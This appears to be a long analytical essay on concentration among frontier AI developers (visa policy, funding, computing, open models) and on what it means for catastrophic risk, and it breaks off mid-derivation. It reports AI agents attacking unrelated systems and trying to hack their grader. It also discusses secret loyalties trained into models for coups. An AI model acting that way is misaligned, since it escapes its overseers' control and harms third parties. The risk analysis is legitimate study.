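| Google | 4,040 | 179 | 1,050 |
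| Meta | 1,790 | 295 | 1,555 |
| Apple | 1,660 | 5 | 823 |
| Microsoft | 1,240 | 10 | 1,394 |

Google had almost four applications for every approval, even though its applications cover a shorter period. Microsoft runs one of the largest research laboratories in the industry but applied for only ten research scientists, so it probably files most of its researchers under other occupations, such as data scientist. Also, much of the work on a frontier model is software engineering. An engineer who keeps 100,000 processors running during a training run is a frontier developer, but these records don't distinguish her from someone who maintains a shopping website.

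### What the AI labs' filings show

Four large technology companies cut their H-1B filings in early 2026, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia increased theirs. Anthropic had 59 certified labor condition applications from January to March, up from 10 a year earlier. OpenAI went from 20 to 63, and Nvidia from 641 to 765. Over the same period, applications fell by 3% at Meta, 20% at Microsoft, 30% at Amazon and 64% at Google, according to a Business Insider analysis reported by Business Today.

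The labs' percentage increases are large because the labs file few applications. The government certified 115,054 applications in those three months, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2026), and Anthropic and OpenAI together accounted for about one in 940. Both companies were also growing quickly. If they hired several times as many people as a year before, their filings could rise this much without any change in the share of foreigners among their hires.

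The filings don't show that the labs were paying the fee, although *OpenAI and Nvidia CEOs didn’t flinch at Trump’s $100,000 H-1B visa fee* (Munis, 2026) presents the increase as a sign that they were. Munis also explains that Nvidia's 765 filings include promotions and transfers from other employers, and that the fee applied mainly to people coming from abroad.

The timing of applications is another reason for doubt. Employers can file a labor condition application at most six months before a job starts, and lottery winners cannot start before 1 October, so applications certified by the end of March are too early for that spring's winners. The national figures fit this timetable. Certified applications rose from 124,440 in January to March 2025 to 228,249 in April to June, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *LCA (H-1B, H-1B1, and E-3) Temporary Specialty Occupations Program* (2025).

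Most of the labs' applications were therefore probably for people who already had H-1B status, either their own staff or recruits from other companies. If many were recruits, large employers had sponsored them through the lottery and the labs then hired them away, the opposite of what the lock-in hypothesis predicts. Published totals don't show how many of the 122 applications at Anthropic and OpenAI were for such recruits.

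The fall at Google is also hard to interpret. Google had almost four applications per approval, so it could have stopped filing most of them without hiring fewer people. It was laying off staff in some teams, so it may have needed fewer new workers, foreign or American.

*Trump's immigration policy is so harmful to talent that Anthropic mentioned it* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when Anthropic filed to go public, it warned investors that changes in immigration policy could make it harder to recruit and keep qualified people. Companies list a very wide range of risks in such filings, so the warning is weak evidence by itself. But in 2023 Anthropic had already told the government that it had used H-1B visas to fill some advanced jobs and that limits on the programme made hiring difficult.

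Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI both spoke favourably about the $100,000 fee when it began. A year later TechNet, a trade association whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google and Meta, asked USCIS to withdraw a separate proposal for a $103,265 fee. High fees could in theory protect large companies from smaller rivals, but these members apparently expect the proposed fee to hurt them more than that protection would help, or at least they aren't willing to defend it in public.

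### PhDs who turn down start-ups

The best evidence that visas steer people towards large companies comes from a survey by Michael Roach of Cornell University and John Skrentny of the University of California San Diego. From 2010 they asked science and engineering doctoral students at 39 leading American universities what kind of job they wanted, and then followed them into work. *Why foreign STEM PhDs are unlikely to work for US technology startups* (Roach and Skrentny, 2019) covers 2,324 people whose first job was in industrial research and development. Of these, 15.8% of the Americans worked at a start-up, compared with 6.8% of the foreign PhDs.

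Foreign and American PhDs were equally likely to apply to start-ups and to get offers from them, but foreign PhDs with a start-up offer were 56% less likely than Americans to work at one.

The 56% gap could be in likelihood or in odds, and it is large either way. Economists often estimate such gaps with logistic regression, which compares odds (the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't), and then describe the result as a likelihood. If 40% of Americans with a start-up offer accept it, a 56% lower likelihood would mean that 17.6% of foreign PhDs accept, while 56% lower odds would mean that about 23% do. Roach and Skrentny write "less likely", and the simple shares of the whole sample give nearly the same result, since 6.8% is 57% below 15.8%.

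Lefkowitz's *Visa Concerns Deter Foreign-Born PhDs from Working in Startups* reports that foreign students expressed more interest in start-ups than American students did, were more willing to take risks and cared less about high pay. These answers suggest that foreign students don't simply prefer big companies. The students answered before they had jobs, so they weren't justifying a choice they had already made.

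Roach and Skrentny attribute part of the gap to visa sponsorship, which established companies are more likely to offer. A graduate may turn down a start-up because it won't sponsor her, because she doubts it can manage the process or because she would lose her right to work if it failed. Lefkowitz notes that the researchers found no direct link to visa policy, so some of the gap could have other causes. Start-ups may make foreign candidates worse offers, for instance, or Americans may more often know the founders. The gap varies by field. In physics, 10.9% of foreign PhDs and 15.2% of Americans joined start-ups, according to Physics World's *Visa policies may restrict access to talent for US tech start-ups*.

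Foreign PhDs' later job moves support the visa explanation. Those who began at an established company and then got a green card were more likely to move to a start-up than to another established company. A green card removes the need for a sponsor, so we would expect this pattern if visas had kept them from joining start-ups. It isn't proof, because by then they had also gained experience and savings, which make it easier to take a job at a young company.

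In a second article, Roach and Skrentny (2021) looked at the largest technology companies. After they allowed for differences such as field and ability, about 23% of PhDs on H-1B visas worked at a company like Google or Amazon, compared with 14% of American citizens. The two groups did not differ significantly in pay or hours worked, so the large companies don't seem to be attracting visa holders by paying them more than Americans, or using the visa to pay them less.

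If half of the PhDs entering industry are foreign and the two groups behave as in these surveys, the large technology companies hire 18.5% of new PhDs and start-ups hire 11.3%. If the foreign PhDs behaved like the Americans, the figures would be 14% and 15.8%, so start-ups would hire about 40% more PhDs. This rough calculation gives an upper estimate of the effect of visas, because it attributes the whole gap to them and assumes that start-ups could afford everyone who wanted to join.

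These results predate the AI boom. The people in the first survey earned their doctorates between 2010 and 2016, when a young AI company rarely had a billion dollars. The results should still apply fairly well to a small new lab with a year or two of funding, but much less to OpenAI, which has about 5,000 employees and can sponsor people as easily as an established company can. Today the visa probably favours OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Google, over whoever might challenge them next.

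### When the lottery decides

The lottery avoids selection effects because chance determines which of two similar start-ups gets more of the workers it applied for. If the luckier start-ups then do better on average, the extra workers are very likely the reason.

Stephen Dimmock, Jiekun Huang and Scott Weisbenner (2019) used this method on start-ups that had applied for H-1B workers. Those that won a larger share of the visas they sought were more likely to raise further outside funding, including from well-regarded venture capital firms, and to go public. They also received more patents, and later patents cited theirs more often. This links H-1B sponsorship to venture capital, since a start-up that loses the lottery also becomes less attractive to investors.

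Munis cites a Richmond Federal Reserve study in which companies that won the H-1B lottery employed more people, earned more revenue and were more likely to survive. The economists linked results from the 2007 lottery, the first that covered all applications, to Census Bureau records of companies and their workers. Munis incorrectly dates the gains to 2020–2023. The wins had limited effects on American-born graduates, so on the whole companies did not hire the foreign workers in place of Americans.

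Both studies concern lotteries held long before the AI boom, and most of the companies in them had nothing to do with AI. They are convincing evidence that a company benefits from hiring the foreign specialists it wants. It doesn't follow that the lottery increases concentration, because large companies lose most of their candidates too.

Large companies can plan for those losses, though. At the 2025 odds of about 35%, a company that enters 1,000 candidates can expect about 350 to be selected, and the number will nearly always fall between 320 and 380. It can therefore enter more people than it needs and be fairly sure of getting enough. A start-up with one candidate has about a 65% chance of getting nobody, and it may be relying on that person to build the product it has promised its investors.

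Large companies can also employ people abroad when their candidates aren't selected in the H-1B lottery. Glennon told the National Foundation for American Policy that, for the most global companies, hiring abroad replaces H-1B hiring at almost a one-to-one rate, though her research also predates the AI boom.

Such a move gives Canada another researcher but leaves Google's share of the world's AI talent the same, because the researcher still works for Google. A start-up that loses the H-1B lottery, however, often loses the researcher altogether, perhaps to Google's office in Toronto.

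### How easily visa holders change jobs

Initial sponsorship by large companies would matter less if workers could change employers freely once they had a visa. In fiscal 2025 USCIS approved 68,167 petitions for H-1B workers to change employers, 37% of all the petitions that let someone start work for a new employer. The National Foundation for American Policy, which favours more skilled immigration, argues that this answers critics who compare H-1B workers to indentured servants.

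About 700,000 people work in the United States on H-1B visas, by the foundation's estimate, so roughly one in ten changed employers that year. That is good evidence against the claim that they can't leave. But we can't tell from this figure how many more would have moved without the visa, or how many had just lost their jobs and needed a new sponsor within 60 days. The figure also doesn't separate moves between large employers, such as from Microsoft to Amazon, from moves to new labs.

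Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie (2019) came closer to measuring the restriction, using a large national survey of graduates. Workers on temporary visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar Americans. But many moved as soon as they got a green card, which suggests that waiting for it had held them back. Hunt and Xie estimated that mobility was about 20% lower during the application.

The effect is modest on average but may be larger for the people who matter most to a new lab. Indian and Chinese researchers face the longest waits, and a start-up is the riskiest employer to move to while waiting. Still, many foreign PhDs get through the immigration system fairly quickly. In Roach and Skrentny's 2021 data, 68% had permanent residence or a sponsor for it after three to nine years in industry.

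If the cost of training frontier models grows 2.4-fold a year, someone who waits three years before leaving to start a lab will face training costs about 14 times as high (2.4³) as when she first had the idea.

### Founders from abroad

Many immigrants start AI companies, which is the strongest evidence against the view that immigration mainly supplies staff to the largest employers. In *Immigrants and U.S. Billion-Dollar Companies*, Anderson (2026) counted 775 private American start-ups worth at least $1 billion in April 2026. Of these, 455 (59%) had at least one immigrant founder, and 183 (24%) had a founder who first came to the United States as an international student.

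The list includes several of the companies that build frontier models or hope to:

| Company | Immigrant founders, with the country Anderson gives |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Elon Musk (South Africa), Ilya Sutskever (Canada), Wojciech Zaremba (Poland) |
| Anthropic | Jack Clark (United Kingdom) |
| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever (Canada), Daniel Gross (Israel) |
| Anysphere, the maker of Cursor | Sualeh Asif (Pakistan), Arvid Lunnemark (Sweden) |
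| Perplexity | Aravind Srinivas (India), Denis Yarats (Belarus) |

Anderson infers that few of the 455 companies would exist in America if their immigrant founders had not been able to come. That goes too far for a company like Anthropic. Only one of its seven co-founders, Clark, is on his list, and other researchers might have started it without him. The argument is much stronger for the 55% of the companies that had no American-born founder.

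The count also doesn't measure the effect of the H-1B in particular. Some of Anderson's founders arrived as refugees or small children, others through relatives or employers. The United States has no visa for people who want to start a company, and he writes that there is generally no reliable way for a foreigner to found one and stay. The House of Representatives passed a start-up visa in 2022, but it never became law. A foreign researcher who wants to start a lab therefore often has to work for someone else for some years first. The list can't include people who gave up the idea during that time.

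Sponsorship can have opposite effects at different points in a career. In the first years, it gives large companies more than their share of foreign researchers. Later, some of these researchers use their permanent residence, experience building models and investor contacts to compete with their former employers. A few such people are enough to change the number of frontier developers, so the visa could concentrate the workforce and still add competitors. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

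### The 89% fall in AI migration

Both effects depend on people continuing to come. Stanford HAI's chart shows that net migration of AI researchers and developers to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. Stanford HAI reports this as a fall in the number moving there, but the chart subtracts departures from arrivals, so it doesn't show that arrivals fell by 89%.

Net flow can fall sharply even when arrivals hardly change. Suppose 1,000 researchers arrive in one year and 800 leave, for a net gain of 200. If arrivals then fall to 950 and departures rise to 928, the net gain drops by 89%, to 22, although arrivals have fallen by only 5%. The American figure is also still positive, so more of the people in the chart were moving to the country than leaving it.

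Comparing 2025 only with 2017 obscures the timing of the fall, which came after 2022. On the chart's scale, net flow fell 92% in three years, from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. The 89% fall since 2017 implies a 2017 value of about 236 (26.0 ÷ 0.11), so net flow was more than a third higher in 2022 than in 2017. The $100,000 visa fee can't explain much of the fall, because it began in September 2025. Layoffs at technology companies, better jobs in other countries and worries about future visa rules are all possible causes, but the chart doesn't separate their effects.

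The chart also excludes AI talent identified in China, which is a serious gap because China has most of the frontier developers outside the United States and supplies many of the foreign students in American doctoral programmes. The chart makes the American position look worse than it is if Chinese researchers have kept coming, but the true fall could be larger if more of them are going home.

If fewer foreign researchers came to the United States, researchers' pay would rise, and Google or Anthropic can afford that more easily than a new lab can. Some of those who stay away will work in the same companies' foreign offices, and others may build AI companies in London, Toronto or Beijing, if they can find the money and computing power there.

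## How the channels combine and how concentrated frontier development is

Separately, the three channels have modest or mixed effects on the number of frontier developers. They could matter more together if a company with more funding than its rivals then gains a lead in researchers, whose work brings in still more funding.

### A possible feedback loop

Suppose a lab raises $10 billion. It spends most of the money on computing power, and it can afford to sponsor any foreign researcher it wants, because even the proposed fee of $103,265 is trivial to it. Researchers join for the computing power and, if they need a visa, because the lab is unlikely to close and leave them without a sponsor. They build a better model, and investors offer more money at a higher valuation. Doctoral students train on the leading companies' software, chips and models, and many then go to work for those companies.

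The first link is easy to confirm. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The evidence for the other links is more mixed:

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Funding buys computing | Anthropic's spending | Measured |
| Funding pays for sponsorship | Ten petitions at the proposed fee would take a third of a $3 million round and almost nothing from a $30 billion one | Cost measured, effect on hiring plausible |
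| Sponsorship attracts researchers | Foreign PhDs joined start-ups less than half as often as Americans | Gap measured, visas a plausible cause |
| Computing attracts researchers | Younger researchers moved to large companies after 2017, but those companies also paid the most | Plausible |
| Researchers' results attract funding | Start-ups that won more visas in the lottery raised more money, but few of them worked on AI | Measured for ordinary start-ups, plausible at the frontier |
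| Training on the leaders' tools sends graduates to the leaders | Companies supply much of the software and some of the chips, but rivals can use most of the same tools | Doubtful |

Even if every link holds, the leader's advantage may not keep growing. In the model of research progress that Tadepalli uses, a company with 20% more researchers and 20% more computing than its rival makes 20% more progress. Whether that lead then grows depends on how much more money investors give the leader. Suppose a company with r times its rival's progress raises rᵉ times as much money for the next round. If e is 1.5, the 20% lead grows to 31% and then to 51%. If e is 0.5, it shrinks to 10% and then to 5%. Rivals also reduce the lead when they copy the leader's methods.

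Nobody has estimated e for frontier developers, but in one case the company that had raised more money did not keep extending its lead. By June 2026 OpenAI had raised almost one and a half times as much venture capital as Anthropic, but by November investors valued Anthropic more highly.

### Counting the leading developers

Stanford HAI takes its counts of "notable" models from Epoch AI, whose staff hand-pick models that advance the state of the art, have historical significance or attract many citations. The list isn't exhaustive, and it includes some small research models. Companies made nearly all of the 95 models from 2025. OpenAI made 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic 7 and xAI 5, while DeepSeek, LG and Tsinghua University made 4 each.

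The four-firm share was therefore about 52%. The HHI was about 900, which is equivalent to eleven equal-sized developers and is half the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Akimitsu calculated an HHI of about 490 from each organisation's releases that year, little more than half as high, so counting only notable models makes the field look more concentrated.

The group of leading companies has changed more than its combined share of notable models. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft helped make about 47% of these models from 2014 to 2025. But Meta made only three in 2025, and Microsoft was not among the 20 organisations Stanford HAI lists for that year, even though both companies had plenty of money.

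In the report's February 2026 data, 50 notable models came from the United States and 30 from China. Stanford HAI's website lists 59 and 35, probably because Epoch AI keeps adding models to its database. By either count, the United States made about five notable models for every three from China.

These counts treat a model from the University of Illinois the same as OpenAI's best. Ranking models by ability gives a much shorter list. When Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each had 53. If only these four companies count as frontier developers, the HHI is at least 2,500, its value when all four have equal shares.

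Chip suppliers are even more concentrated. Stanford HAI reports that Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, so the HHI for chip designers must exceed 3,600. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the leading chips, including those of Nvidia's main competitors.

### Open models and falling costs

Other developers are often only months behind. Some of the strongest publish open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download to run or adapt the model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared these models with the best closed ones on a single index of test scores. For each open model, he looked for the first day the public could use a closed model that scored at least as well.

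On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

Open models' lag behind the frontier grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. At their earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95. Open models have therefore kept up with a fast-moving frontier but haven't clearly gained on it.

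The measured lag of open models also depends on the choice of test. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months, but its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on the questions. No public comparison includes the stronger models that the leading labs haven't released.

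Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and supports open software, is more optimistic. Its *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At those rates, open models would close their current 4.4-month gap in less than a year. But in the comparison of 17 tests, the gap was smallest in January 2025, so it is far from certain that open models will catch up.

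Open weights spread the use of good models further than the ability to build them. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after announcing Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Once the weights were public, companies with spare chips could run the model themselves. A start-up can also adapt the model without paying for a full training run. But running or adapting it doesn't give the start-up Moonshot's training methods, and the start-up would have to wait for someone to publish the next version.

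The cost of using a model of a given ability is also falling rapidly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games falls 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science test for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents a question. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

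Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new level, by 66% a quarter, and about half as fast two years later. One possible reason is that a developer can charge extra until its rivals catch up. If so, a technical lead soon loses much of its value. Selling at a loss explains only a small part of the decline. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have allowed AI companies to do this, but covering all of OpenAI's costs in early 2026 would have required prices only a little over twice as high.

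Cheaper use of AI models helps customers more than would-be developers, who have to pay for training. Training costs are also falling because researchers are finding more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. At that rate, a developer four months behind the leader needs about 55% of the computing for an equivalent model. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts the yearly saving for followers at 16-fold to 60-fold, which would reduce that share to between 26% and 40%. These are large savings for a company that is already rich, but one with a hundredth of the leader's computing would still fall far short.

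### The Chinese comparison

Chinese developers have come close to the frontier without the American visa system. Most of their researchers are Chinese citizens, who can join a start-up in Beijing as easily as they can join Alibaba, and can quit either job without losing the right to stay in China.

Chinese developers are also funded differently. Alibaba can fund its models from its online shopping and cloud businesses, and DeepSeek grew out of its founder's hedge fund. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai raised venture capital, but MiniMax and Z.ai went public when they were far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic.

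Many Chinese researchers also trained in China. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent*, traced the careers of about 200 people who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had studied and worked only in China, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. DeepSeek is a single company with an unusual preference for young Chinese graduates, so the share with American experience may be higher elsewhere.

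Stanford HAI's chart of organisations can be used to compare concentration in the two countries, though it lists only 20 and counts joint models more than once.

| Notable models in 2025 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Models credited to listed organisations | 52 | 33 |
| Largest developer | OpenAI, 19 | Alibaba, 11 |
| Four-firm share | 83% | 67% |
| HHI | 2,230 | 1,720 |

China's field was a little less concentrated than America's, as we would expect if American venture capital and visas favour a few companies. But five more models from Alibaba would have made the two countries' HHIs equal, so the difference could easily be chance.

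Chinese companies have less computing capacity than the leading developers, partly because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre. Chinese companies have other data centres and rent chips abroad, but computing was still scarce, as Moonshot's suspended subscriptions show. A developer can evidently stay only a few months behind the frontier with much less computing than the leaders have.

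However, it is easier to follow the leading developers than to lead. Chinese developers can read published research, build on other companies' open models, and train their own models on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. It is unclear how much more slowly Chinese models would improve if American developers stopped making progress.

The H-1B is still important in America, despite China's success. China trains enough computer scientists to staff several developers, but in the United States more than half of new doctorates in AI software fields go to people from abroad. A rule that makes it harder for them to join a start-up therefore affects a large part of the workforce.

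### How much does computing explain?

There is a strong case that computing is the main cause of concentration. Universities have many able researchers, but on their own they produced only one notable model in 2025. Moonshot had a model that customers wanted but not enough chips to serve them. Finding good ideas may also depend on large computers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a model design that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A team that has only enough computing for the small run might discard the idea.

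But computing power can't explain why some of the companies that own the most of it are behind. Amazon sells computing to both OpenAI and Anthropic, yet its best open model, Ergo, is about three months behind one from a start-up that ran short of chips. Amazon designed Ergo to be cheap, so it may not be the best model the company could make. But Meta and Microsoft have also spent heavily on computing without staying among the leaders.

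New figures on how Anthropic trains its models, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), strengthen the case that people and ideas matter. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, which Kaplan credits to rapid improvements in algorithms. Three earlier versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but later training raised their scores on Anthropic's index of abilities from 130 to 133 and then 140.

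A training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, assuming that one Nvidia H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. The run would take about 70 million chip-hours. Anthropic spent about 70 times as much on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. If final runs account for 10% of research computing, as Denain and Wu estimated for OpenAI in 2024, all the research computing behind such a model would cost about $1.4 billion, which is less than the roughly $8 billion that Safe Superintelligence has raised.

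Computing is still a serious obstacle, because Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations leaves out some of the best. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the computing behind frontier models, argues in a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models probably took more than that. A newcomer would also lack Anthropic's efficient training methods, many of which the company discovered through years of experiments on its own computers. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, says that algorithms produced many of the recent gains but that computing remains an important basis for research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

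Tadepalli's model allows a rough comparison between the effects of visas and computing. Suppose a challenger has as many researchers as the leader but a tenth of its research computing. Equal computing would make the challenger's progress 2.8 times as fast (10^0.45). If visas no longer kept foreign PhDs away from start-ups, start-ups might hire 40% more PhDs, by the upper estimate from Roach and Skrentny's surveys. That would make progress about 1.2 times as fast (1.4^0.55). The visa effect matters to a small lab's finances and speed, but the effect of the computing gap is far larger.

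The effect of venture capital is harder to separate from that of computing because venture capital pays for so much of the computing. One way to gauge it is to remove OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which all depended on outside investors, from the American count for 2025. Google would then have 12 of the remaining 21 models, and the American HHI would rise from about 2,230 to 3,790. Without venture capital, the figure could be lower than 3,790 if other companies had taken the three labs' place, or higher if the labs' researchers had stayed at Google. Investors may also have turned down teams that could have succeeded. Two more labs with five notable models each, as many as xAI had, would have lowered the actual HHI from 2,230 to about 1,700. Venture capital has therefore probably reduced concentration among American developers, though less than it could have if investors had backed more of them.

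No comparable estimate exists for corporate-funded university centres. Of the three channels, they probably affect the number of developers least, because graduates come from many universities and most of what they learn is useful to any employer. The centres are more likely to reduce the variety of approaches that developers try.

These proportions may change as AI systems do more of the research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, attributes 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli puts the share below half, because Anthropic would also have expanded its research computing. On either estimate, companies are beginning to use computing for research labour as well as for experiments. A company with enough money could then speed up its research without hiring more PhDs or sponsoring more visas, and a start-up with excellent researchers but few chips would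 find it harder to keep up.

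## What fewer developers mean for catastrophic risk

In discussions of AI, a catastrophe usually means a disaster that kills a very large number of people or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. Someone could cause one by using AI to seize power or build weapons, or developers could lose control of their own systems. Having few developers makes some of these disasters more likely and others less likely.

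### Seizing power without followers

Taking over a country illegally has always required the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work. The head of a company or government could replace staff with AI systems that obey no one else. Someone with access to training could build a secret loyalty into a model, which might pass it on when it helps to build later models. A small group could also keep exclusive use of a system far better than any other at hacking, strategy or designing weapons.

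Exclusive access of that kind depends on the number of developers. A superb hacking system is much less useful for a coup if three rivals can defend themselves with equally good systems. No developer has such a lead among public models, since the best open-weight model was about three months behind in December 2026. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, a developer a few months ahead might improve faster than its followers. Outsiders also can't easily compare unreleased models.

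A president who wants obedient AI soldiers needs only one willing supplier, and is more likely to find one among ten companies than among two. The risk that someone secretly makes a model loyal to them depends less on the number of companies than on how many people inside each could notice and object. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, but a shareholder vote doesn't let anyone secretly alter a model. That would require control over training and over whoever checks it.

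### When every system has the same flaw

Developers that train their models in nearly the same way can all make the same mistake. Suppose each of four developers has a 10% chance of producing a model with a dangerous hidden flaw. If their methods are unrelated, the chance that all four models are flawed is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. If they all use the same method, the chance is 10%.

Shared methods also reduce the chance that at least one model is flawed, from 34% (1 − 0.9⁴) to 10%. Shared methods are therefore safer if one flawed system is enough to cause a catastrophe, but more dangerous if sound systems could contain a flawed one. Anthropic's chief executive expects sound systems to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

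Incidents at several companies suggest that different developers' systems share some weaknesses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including his own. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Defenders would then need a system without the same fault.

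More developers would reduce the risk only if their methods differed. A newcomer that copies the leaders' published methods, or trains its own model on the outputs of their models, may copy their faults too. AMI Labs, which is pursuing an alternative to language models, would add more protection against a shared flaw than another company building a chatbot.

### Who can check the developers

Companies are often the first to find out that their products are dangerous. Asbestos companies saw the damage to their own workers' lungs, and Exxon had good evidence of climate change by the late 1970s. As Bak-Coleman and colleagues recount, neither industry disclosed what it knew, and the public learned how serious the harm was only as independent research accumulated. Independent research on AI needs people who understand frontier models and don't work for the companies that build them, but most new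 AI PhDs in North America go into industry.

Even outside experts can't see much without the developers' permission. Anthropic let METR, an evaluator, study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose whether they depended on the missing evidence. Readers can't check that evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement.

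An evaluator has a stronger reason to stay on good terms with each developer when there are only a few, because falling out with one of four means losing a quarter of the developers it can evaluate. There is no sign that this affected METR's conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to avoid helping other AI developers, so competition caused some of the secrecy. A developer without rivals would not have that reason to hide its methods, but it could still want to hide embarrassing results.

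### Companies and their regulators

Regulatory capture happens when an industry comes to dominate the officials meant to oversee it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler, who thought industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. It also cites Thomas Metcalf, who considers AI especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

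Small groups also find it easier to organise, as the economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry $1 billion a year, and a campaign to defeat it would cost $100 million. With four equal companies, each would save $250 million a year, so any one would gain by paying for the whole campaign. With a hundred, each would save $10 million a year, and every company would prefer the others to pay. Trade associations partly solve this problem for industries with many companies.

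Researchers in Edinburgh, Dublin, Delft and Pittsburgh analysed 100 news stories for signs of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. The stories were published around four events between 2023 and 2025: the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 cases that fitted 27 established patterns of capture. Many were attempts to shape how officials see the issue, often by claiming that regulation stifles innovation. Others involved violations or disputed readings of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Some former policymakers had also gone to work for large AI companies.

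The team acknowledges that it cannot show that companies' attempts at capture cause citizens to lose political power, though it thinks the attempts suggest such a loss. The cases are also limited to those that journalists reported, and an attempt to influence a law may fail. To find out whether concentration makes capture worse, researchers would need to compare AI today with an industry that has many small companies, or with AI when it had more developers.

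Regulatory capture can also either increase or reduce the number of developers. Companies can argue for fewer rules by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and fewer rules would make it cheaper to enter the field and easier to build something dangerous. Established companies could instead support rules that only they can afford to follow. Amodei writes that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture for advocating regulation. Looking at motives alone can't settle such a dispute, because a rule that protects the public can also protect the leading companies.

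### A model of the race

The best-known argument for having fewer developers is that competitors cut corners to win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned it into a mathematical model, which a journal published in 2016. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and the model has these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| n | Number of teams |
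| c | A team's capability, a random number between 0 and µ |
| µ | How much capability matters compared with cutting corners |
| s | The safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 to 1 |

The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own.

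The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se, and the team gains seε/µ on average. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

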